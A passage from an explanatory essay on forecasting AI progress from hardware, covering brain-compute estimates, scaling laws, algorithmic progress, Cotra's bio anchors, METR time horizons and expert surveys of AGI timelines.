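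Memory is a smaller part of the explanation. If each synapse stores about one byte, the brain holds 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a network the size of a human brain, couldn't store the strengths of all its synapses, so he had to regenerate the wiring at every step. Carlsmith estimates that matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, an Nvidia processor from 2017, although a few dozen at most would provide 10^15 FLOP/s. But Roadrunner already had about 10^14 bytes of memory, and Sequoia, the fastest machine of June 2012, had more than 10^15, so allowing for memory delays parity by only about four years.

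Moving data may matter more than arithmetic speed for imitating a brain. On HPCG, a benchmark that tests data movement, no machine passed 10^15 FLOP/s until the American supercomputer Summit did in 2018. If HPCG is a better guide than the official benchmark, computers reached parity with the brain ten years later than the table suggests.

Alternatively, the estimates of the brain's computing power may be too low. Henry Markram, who led a large project to simulate brains, thought that a very detailed simulation would need 10^18 FLOP/s, which would mean that supercomputers matched the brain in 2022. If the right figure is 10^21, no supercomputer has reached it, and at the pace since 2020 none will until about 2049. The two largest AI data centres together may already exceed that figure when they calculate with low-precision numbers, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough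 for synapses. An underestimate would explain why the machines of 2008 fell short of the brain. But running GPT-3 took only a small fraction of even the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range, so a very high figure for the brain wouldn't show that machines need as much computing power to do the same tasks.

The most basic objection is that operations per second is the wrong measure. Machines matched people at arithmetic before the electronic computer existed. Zuse's Z3 could add faster than the person with a pencil in Nordhaus's comparison. A brain estimated from its synapses to perform 10^15 operations a second completes one written addition every seven seconds. Moravec explained the contrast by evolution, which shaped brains to find food and escape predators but gave them no reason to be good at arithmetic. He concluded that the brain is mostly a special-purpose machine. That makes any single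 number for its power, including his own, very hard to interpret.

### Whether the hardware was necessary

Moravec replied to such objections that computing power isn't enough by itself but that little happens without it. He recalled that from the 1950s until around 1990, AI researchers had to work with computers that ran about a million instructions a second. His adviser, John McCarthy, held that these machines were sufficient and was waiting for new ideas. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Moravec called this "a giant mistake" (Hanson and Moravec 1998). He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and takes trillions of operations a second.

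He was right about the methods that have worked since. A computer doing a million operations a second would take about four days to produce each token (a word or part of a word) with GPT-3. This doesn't rule out a better program that could have run on McCarthy's machines. But computers didn't have to match the brain's computing power to read print or recognize speech. Programs began to read print reliably at 10 million instructions a second and to recognize continuous speech at about 100 million, far below any estimate for a whole brain.

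Hanson asked whose computers were supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. He pointed out that if it were the median researcher's, the way to speed up AI would be to give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. His question reveals a gap in forecasts of when computers will match the brain's computing power, which estimate when such a machine will exist but not when someone will use it for AI.

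Moravec also named the evidence that would prove him wrong. If robots still lacked some animal or human skill after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain, he would accept that brains have an ability that computers lack. But a missing skill could also result from inadequate software or an underestimate of the brain's computing power, so robots could fail for many years without settling whether his hypothesis or the opposite one is right.

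### Twenty watts

Most estimates of the brain's power consumption lie between 10 and 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. LineShine draws as much as two million brains. For a fairer comparison, the next table gives the power that each machine uses for every 10^15 operations a second, the figure that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain:

| Machine | Power for 10^15 operations a second |
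|---|---|
| Roadrunner (2008) | 2.3 million watts |
| LineShine (2026) | 19,000 watts |
| V100 (2017), short numbers | 3,000 watts |
| H100 (2022), short numbers | 700 watts |
| Human brain | 20 watts |

On this figure, the brain is about 1,000 times as efficient as LineShine and 35 times as efficient as an H100. But the result depends on the estimate of how much computing it takes to match the brain. If 10^13 operations per second are enough, a fraction of an H100 drawing 7 watts could do it, and the chip is already more efficient than the brain. If it takes 10^17, the brain is 3,500 times as efficient as the chip.

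The difference in energy use is greater for learning. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years. At LineShine's efficiency, training GPT-3 would take about 1.7 million kilowatt-hours, roughly 320 times as much. But a person's education is lost when they die, while a manufacturer, as Moravec pointed out, has to train a program only once, and every copy is then "born" fully educated. Divided among a few hundred copies, the energy for training GPT-3 would be no more per copy than one brain uses in those thirty years.

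Energy use is a weak reason to expect computers to stay behind the human brain. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, running 10^15 operations a second on Roadrunner cost about $230 an hour in electricity. On LineShine it costs about $2 an hour, which is less than most people earn.

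## How much ability added computing power has bought

A computer with as much computing power as the brain doesn't necessarily have the brain's abilities, so a forecaster needs some other way to estimate what a machine can do from its operations per second. Premise 5, that a few decades of growth are enough for machines to surpass humans, depends on how much ability added computing power brings. The simplest way to measure this is to take tasks that computers have done for decades and see how much their performance improved with each tenfold increase in computing power.

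### Five fields with long records

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure how much added computing power has improved results in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They rated the game programs in Elo points, where a lead of 242 points means an expected score of about 80 per cent. They judged weather forecasting by the average error of the American government's temperature forecasts, and protein folding by a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. They judged oil exploration by the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells.

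| Field | Data points | Yearly growth in computing power | Gain from ten times the power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 38% | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 95% | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather | 18 to 22 | 51% | error smaller by about ⅓ °F | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 145% | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil (BP) | 33 | 70% | 43 percentage points | 85% |

The last column is the share of the variation in performance explained by a straight-line fit to the logarithm of computing power.

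In all five fields, steady gains needed exponentially more computing power. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. Computing power grew 51 per cent a year over those 45 years, or tenfold about eight times. A gain of a third of a degree from each tenfold increase accounts for nearly all of the improvement. At that rate, removing one more degree of error would take about a thousand times as much computing power.

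Steady gains were enough for programs to overtake people at chess because the best human play barely improves. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. By 2021 the best program had a rating of 3547.

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding but could work out the computing power of only five models, so the growth rate of 145 per cent is little more than a guess. They had hoped to study four oil companies but had usable data only for BP. The BP figure also can't hold in general. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020, and at 43 percentage points for every tenfold increase, its success rate would have risen by more than 200 points. The figures are consistent only because they also estimate that the success rate from a given amount of computing fell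 by 14 points a year.

A bigger problem is that computing power can "explain" improvement in this sense without having caused it. Programs improved over the same years as the hardware, so comparing performance with computing power alone attributes both sets of gains to hardware. For chess, the researchers measured computing power in positions examined per second, which better code can also raise. They also cite a test which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on one ordinary PC processor from 1994, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power. That result is hard to reconcile with a figure of only 12 per cent for everything except computing power.

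Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields test the effect directly, for example by running a weather calculation for twice as long and checking whether the forecast improves. Such tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't show that 88 per cent is the right share for chess. Thompson and colleagues also concede that their figures for computing power implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

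### Scaling laws

For language models, researchers can vary the computation and keep the method fixed. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They measured each model's loss, which works as follows. The model reads some text and gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, so a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. When the researchers divided the training computation, C, in the best way they could find, the loss followed a simple rule:

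loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

For ten times the computation, the sum is:

1. 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11 per cent.
2. If the loss was 3.0 before, the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−3.0), or 5.0 per cent.
3. The loss is now 2.67, and the probability is 6.9 per cent.

To halve the loss, the developer would need about a million (2^20) times the computation. If the price-performance of chips doubled every two years, a developer with a fixed budget would have to wait 40 years for that much. The computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review for governments. At that rate a millionfold increase would take less than nine years, but it would require more spending.

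These returns are small, but the rule held while computation grew by a factor of 100 million. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the rule's influence to this regularity, which let developers use models trained with little computation to predict how well one trained with far more would do.

They could also be led astray. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra computation should go into a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the model and its training text should grow equally. With ten times the computation, the two recipes are:

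- **2020:** a model 5.4 times as large, with 1.9 times as much text.
- **2022:** a model 3.2 times as large, with 3.2 times as much text.

Hoffmann's team tested their recipe with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It beat an earlier DeepMind model that had 280 billion parameters and was trained with about the same amount of computation. Later researchers traced the 2020 mistake partly to the small size of the models in the experiments. The law for the loss was good, but developers who extrapolated the 2020 recipe wasted a lot of computation on models that were too big for their training text.

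Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, but they noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero, because people don't write predictably enough for anyone to guess every word. Researchers now usually subtract an estimate of this unavoidable loss before fitting the trend. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated it at 1.9 for their text and found an exponent of about 0.09 for the rest, which means that ten times the computation removes nearly a fifth of the avoidable loss.

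Recent work mostly finds that the relation between computing power and ability still holds, within limits. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports scaling laws even in carefully tuned models with a few million parameters, but warns about extrapolating from these laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating any such law as a local description, since the slope can differ from one range to another. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that progress has continued despite predictably declining returns, but that the pace can last only if engineers keep getting more computation out of the same money and electricity, because each equal improvement takes several times as much computation as the one before.

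### From lower loss to better answers

People use language models for tasks such as translating a letter or finding a bug, and the link between loss and performance on such tasks is much less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined published data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists studies of tasks on which larger models do worse, and of others on which they do worse at first and then recover.

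Some abilities also arrive suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, though one might have expected gradual improvement as the models grew. Hardware measurements would not have predicted when this happened, because the improvement came from a better prompt.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They estimated how well the best models, rather than the average one, perform for a given amount of training computation, using the score that only 2 per cent of comparable models exceed. For models trained with 10^24 operations, this score was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on hard competition mathematics.

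Zhang and colleagues then drew the curve for each test from the models of one period and checked it against models from the next few months. On four of six tests, the share of new models above the curve was within two percentage points of what they expected. In mathematics, however, the curve kept rising, which means that developers were getting better results from the same amount of training computation. The comparisons covered only amounts of computation that the researchers already had data for, so they show that the relation is fairly stable from one period to the next, but not that it extends to much larger models.

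### Computing while the model answers

Since late 2024, developers have also used much more computation for each answer. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps, and may compare several attempts, before it replies. A model that uses 350 billion operations per token, as GPT-3 does, needs 3.5 × 10^13 operations for a 100-token reply. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of intermediate steps, it needs about a hundred times as many.

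*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that developers train a model once but need this kind of computation for every question. After about 90 million answers of that length, a model like GPT-3 would have used as much computation in answering as it did in training. The paper also found that accuracy falls as problems get harder, and that larger models can solve harder problems before their accuracy falls. Extra thinking time therefore cannot fully replace a larger model.

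Using more computation per answer has improved models' results, particularly in mathematics and science, where answers are easy to check. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training computation. But this approach may also have diminishing returns. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) considers the hypothesis that the two kinds of computation can replace each other, so that a model with half the training computation and twice the computation per answer does equally well. If so, each further improvement in the answers will also require multiplying the computation used. The hypothesis may be wrong, and the paper acknowledges that long reasoning could differ in kind from training.

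### Algorithms, data and spending

Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers get the same result with less computation. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching AlexNet at recognising images took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 months, faster than Moore's law, although they couldn't tell how far this rate applied to other tasks.

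The best recent attempt to separate algorithms from computation covers many tasks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because models soon get nearly everything right. To connect old benchmarks with new ones, the researchers gave each model a single number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, and chose the numbers that best fitted this formula:

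score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 2.65. The best models gained 0.55 a year.

Ho and colleagues then looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the models differ in size but share a method, so they show what computation does by itself. Capability rose by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of training computation, or about 0.39 for each tenfold increase. With that figure, it is possible to divide up a year's progress:

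1. For a fixed amount of computation, capability rose by about 0.30 a year. This is the part from better algorithms and data, and it is equivalent to needing six times less computation each year.
2. The other 0.25 came from more computation. It corresponds to growth of about 4.4 times a year, close to the fivefold growth in the safety report.
3. If price-performance doubles every two years, better chips supply 0.168 × ln 1.41 ≈ 0.06 of that.
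4. Larger budgets supply the remaining 0.19.

By this reckoning, better chips account for only about a tenth of recent progress. The estimate for algorithms is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year, mostly because the measured benefit of added computation differs between the three generations of Llama. The share for chips varies less, from 8 to 13 per cent depending on the generation used.

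*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives different figures for yearly growth: 1.5 times for hardware, 2.5 times for spending and 3 times for algorithms. Together these multiply to about 11 times a year, and hardware contributes one sixth of that growth on a logarithmic scale. With either set of figures, extrapolating chip performance projects only the smallest of the three factors.

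According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. If the Llama figure applies to OpenAI's models, getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the methods of 2023 would have taken roughly 500 times as much computation.

The causes may not separate so neatly, though. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible for a previously estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed the improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Multiplying the individual gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave only 7.9 because their effects overlapped.

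Most of the missing progress seems to come from the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the amount of computation. In the experiments, the Transformer was 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350 times. The Transformer and the corrected recipe of 2022 together make up 88 per cent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

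That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope would change the 350 a lot. But if it is roughly right, much of the apparently steady algorithmic progress comes from one invention whose benefit grows with computing budgets. Algorithmic progress would then slow if spending slowed. Researchers would also find it harder to recognise the next such invention, since it might look unimpressive in a small test.

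Data may matter more than either the network or its training method. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a small experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, that compared the network designs and training texts of 2019 with those of recent years and found that the better texts made most of the difference. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most "algorithmic" progress might be better data, and adds that changing some of the usual assumptions can shift an estimate almost tenfold. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that three estimates that agree on a yearly gain of about three or four times describe different things, since one concerns the cost of running models and the others the cost of training them.

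### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, made a well-known case for giving computing power most of the credit. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation have far outperformed methods that build in what people know about a subject. Building in knowledge helps at first, he thought, because researchers plan as if their computers will stay the same. But a general method soon does better as more computation becomes available. He attributed this ultimately to Moore's law, in the broad sense of a continuing exponential fall in the cost of computation.

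One of Sutton's examples is chess, where a computer using deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov in 1997. He recalls that researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game "were not good losers". After his essay, developers built much larger language models without writing rules of grammar into them, which fits his argument well.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. That design is human knowledge too, and the networks do badly without it. He also objected that Moore's law was slowing. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist DeLong (2025) accepts the lesson for the problems it has covered so far but asks where it stops applying. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-creator of AlexNet, calls 2020 to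 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

I think Sutton is mostly right about which methods win. The Transformer is a general method, and its advantage grows with computation, as he would predict. But someone had to invent it, and by then computers had been getting faster for seventy years. His essay compares two ways of doing research on a given problem. It gives no rate at which added computation increases ability, so it can't supply the number that premise 5 requires.

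### Scores in 2026

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It scores OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 points (*GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026), compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. This is slightly faster than Epoch AI's trend for the best models since late 2024, which is about 14 points a year.

Scores on individual benchmarks rose much more abruptly. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent when the set came out in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected many faulty problems and cut the set from 50 to 43 problems.

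In the formula of Ho and colleagues, scores on a benchmark stay near zero while a model's capability is well below the difficulty of the test, and then rise steeply over a short range of capability. An index can therefore climb steadily while benchmark scores jump, and low scores on a new benchmark give little warning of a steep rise. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has yet done well on them.

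Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test can depend heavily on something other than the model. The test consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for the same model on the same day.

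The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, keeps a record of play and passes on the model's moves. The foundation got 62.7 per cent with its standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. It got the higher score with a harness that included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, the material available to it at each step. The lower figure is the fair one for comparing models, but the higher one is better evidence of what the whole system can do, and OpenAI reached it without training the model further.

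Machines still fall short in other areas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes robots that can follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar room under controlled conditions, but handle oddly shaped objects and unexpected events poorly. It also cites a study in which AI models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday American culture and 12 per cent of questions about Ethiopian culture. The models ran on the same chips for both sets of questions, and the gap most likely arose because they were trained on far more text about America. Newer models may have narrowed it.

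### Forecasting one ability from hardware

People have sometimes correctly predicted a computer's ability from its hardware. When IBM's engineers planned the hardware for Deep Blue, they expected to gain 200 Elo points for every tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 that Thompson and colleagues measured decades later. By the engineers' rule, a machine 400 points below the champion needs to be a hundred times faster. They could make this calculation because they already had a method that improved with speed, had measured how much it improved, and could rate their machine on the same scale as Kasparov.

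Nobody had such a method for Go in 1997. That year the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 19 years later. It used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, but it also relied on a search method introduced in 2006 and on neural networks that had learned to judge positions. Even a forecaster who knew in 1997 exactly how fast the hardware of 2016 would be couldn't have worked out the date, because the Go programs of 1997 would have made poor use of that hardware.

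Computing power only loosely fits the past playing strength of Go and chess programs. In the data of Thompson and colleagues, the typical Go program is about 400 Elo points away from their fitted line, a gap equivalent to a 40-fold difference in computing power. At the rate computing power grew in the field, that is an error of five or six years. The typical error for chess is also about five years. These errors remain even though both games have rating scales that go back decades and the researchers already knew the results. Nobody has a line of this kind for housework or for running a company, so a forecaster using hardware growth to predict when computers will be able to do those things would also have to guess how much ability added computing power brings.

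## Forecasts now made for the coming decades

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to get round this problem by asking how much computation it would take to train a machine to do what a brain does. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) became the best-known forecast of its kind, although she warned readers that it might contain errors and did not give her employer's official view. She wanted to know when a project could first afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* sets out her method, which comes down to this:

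1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020.
2. Reduce that figure year by year as algorithms improve.
3. Estimate how much computation the largest project could buy each year.
4. Work out the probability, for each year, that the project can buy enough.

Cotra used six "biological anchors" for the first step. Four of them depend on what she called the horizon, the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. The effect of a change is clear at once in a model that predicts the next word, but might take months to show in one that is learning to run a company.

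| Anchor | What the training has to match | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of several years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
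| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The other 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor is based on the roughly 10^24 operations a brain performs in 32 years, assuming 10^15 operations a second, which Carlsmith considers probably enough to match the brain's abilities. Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train in 2022 and was not transformative. Cotra's median for this anchor is ten thousand times higher than 10^24, partly because the devices engineers build are usually much less efficient than natural ones. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a nematode worm.

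Cotra estimated what a project could afford by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to a ceiling of 1 per cent of the largest country's economic output. Only the price assumption draws on the long record of hardware, and its rate of improvement is slower than the average since 1945.

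The result was a probability of about 8 per cent for a transformative model before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100.

### Where the model went wrong

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had concluded that automating AI research would be enough to bring about the other advances. The next year Tom Davidson added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared both versions with what had happened. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the models projected "effective compute" (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figures showed that it had grown 10.7-fold a year.

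Alexander puts the distance between the AI of 2020 and the model's goal at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^12. At a constant rate of growth, the time needed to cover it is:

- At 3.6-fold a year: ln(10^12) ÷ ln 3.6 ≈ 22 years, which gives 2042.
- At 10.7-fold a year: ln(10^12) ÷ ln 10.7 ≈ 12 years, which gives 2032.

These calculations are much simpler than the real model but give similar results. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

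The forecast of hardware prices, which had the longest history behind it, was nearly right, and so was the forecast of spending. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year rather than the 30 per cent Cotra assumed. Correcting that figure alone would move the simple sum's date a decade earlier, to 2033. The algorithm forecast had the shortest history behind it. Its main source, the study of AlexNet's successors, covered six models over seven years, and Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model.

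The date of 2030 is still a forecast, and nothing has yet tested the anchors themselves. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks they are worthless. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on three quantities:

- the computing power available, which anyone can put on a graph;
- what researchers know about building minds, which is much harder to measure;
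- the computing power that a given level of knowledge requires, about which we know almost nothing.

He compares this to a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the disaster would happen without knowing today's minimum.

Yudkowsky also checked Cotra's halving time against past progress. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, researchers should have been able to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with only about twice the computation, using a network design older than the Transformer and no other technique invented after 2017. He found this absurd. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues later supported him: the older LSTM design needed 8 to 29 times as much computation as the Transformer.

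His argument gives the direction of the error but not its size, so it can't provide a better date than Cotra's. Researchers rarely forget a good method, so an estimate based on the methods of 2020 will probably be too high, and a date calculated from it will probably be too late, as Cotra's was.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the date but mostly wrong about the reason. Yudkowsky expected researchers to abandon the current approach for something new, but so far they have progressed faster by improving it. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, counts the "reasoning" models that appeared in 2024 as the sort of change Yudkowsky expected.

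The same reply objects to averaging the anchors. If a forecaster multiplies five guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. The errors cancel this way only if none of the guesses is wildly wrong, and a guess that depends on counting worms may be. Alexander argues in defence that the extreme anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the date. His arithmetic is right, but his defence would be more reassuring if there were an independent reason to believe the middle anchors.

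### The length of task that a model can complete

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, measures what models can do without any reference to brains. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long human experts take over each one. AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(slope × (log of horizon − log of the expert's time))

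The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. The model itself may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert an hour.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has one of 214 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for its own Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The growth rate depends on where the measurement starts. The table takes METR's three doubling times and extends each from those 12 hours to tasks of a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours):

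| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The dates for year-long tasks differ by only about two years, although one trend grows more than twice as fast as another. Measurement errors change the dates even less. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling error that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter, and the correction delays each date by at most about two months.

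The required reliability affects the forecast more. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that, with a doubling time of 170 days, models would reach 80 per cent reliability on month-long tasks about four years later, in 2029. Four years is 8.6 doublings, which implies a starting horizon of about 26 minutes, far below GPT-5's 214 minutes at 50 per cent reliability. Employers who need 99 per cent reliability would have to wait longer.

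METR can no longer measure the best models well. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, including some that the model usually fails. Few of its tasks are long enough, so a handful of results can change the estimate a lot. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR must pay experts to spend days on each one.

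How far the trend applies outside the test is also unclear. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend a doubling time of seven months to 2030 and conclude that AI will then be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4. But the trend measures the length of tasks, and someone who can finish a two-day job isn't twice as capable as someone who can finish a one-day job. O'Neill and colleagues accept that the trend may not hold for real work, which has vaguer instructions and more interruptions than a test.

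Forecasters who know this evidence well have still underestimated short-term progress. Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. By March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she judged her software forecasts "much too conservative". She also predicted that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she explains that she had thought this forecast was plainly wrong but found the case less clear when she checked. Simon and Minsky predicted too much progress in the 1960s, so their errors are a poor guide to whether forecasters today tend to predict too much or too little.

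### From task length to a date

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses METR's time-horizon measurements to predict when companies will have an Automated Coder. The group defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the original version of their model, the forecasters used the time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, then projected when a company would have that much.

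In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. In August the group reported that its forecast dates had become slightly earlier and that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident.

The group still has to decide how long a horizon is enough, which is Yudkowsky's third quantity measured in hours rather than FLOP. Alexander reports that the group guesses AI would begin to improve itself in earnest at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. If that means 120 to 1,000 working hours, the upper figure is about three doublings above the lower one, or 13 months at the group's rate. Because growth is so rapid, the choice of figure has little effect on the date, as with estimates of the brain. But rapid growth doesn't help if the horizon is the wrong thing to measure because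 METR's tasks leave out some part of a programmer's job.

These forecasts also rest on a short record. METR's series starts in 2019 and the fast trend in 2024. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, the typical error of a five-year forecast is about three times the size of the yearly shocks with seven years of data, and about four times with two. Nobody has enough data to estimate the size of those shocks for time horizons.

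### Surveys, and what the questions ask

Surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and also questions superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. It uses a strict definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), based on answers from April and May, the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI comes by then, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

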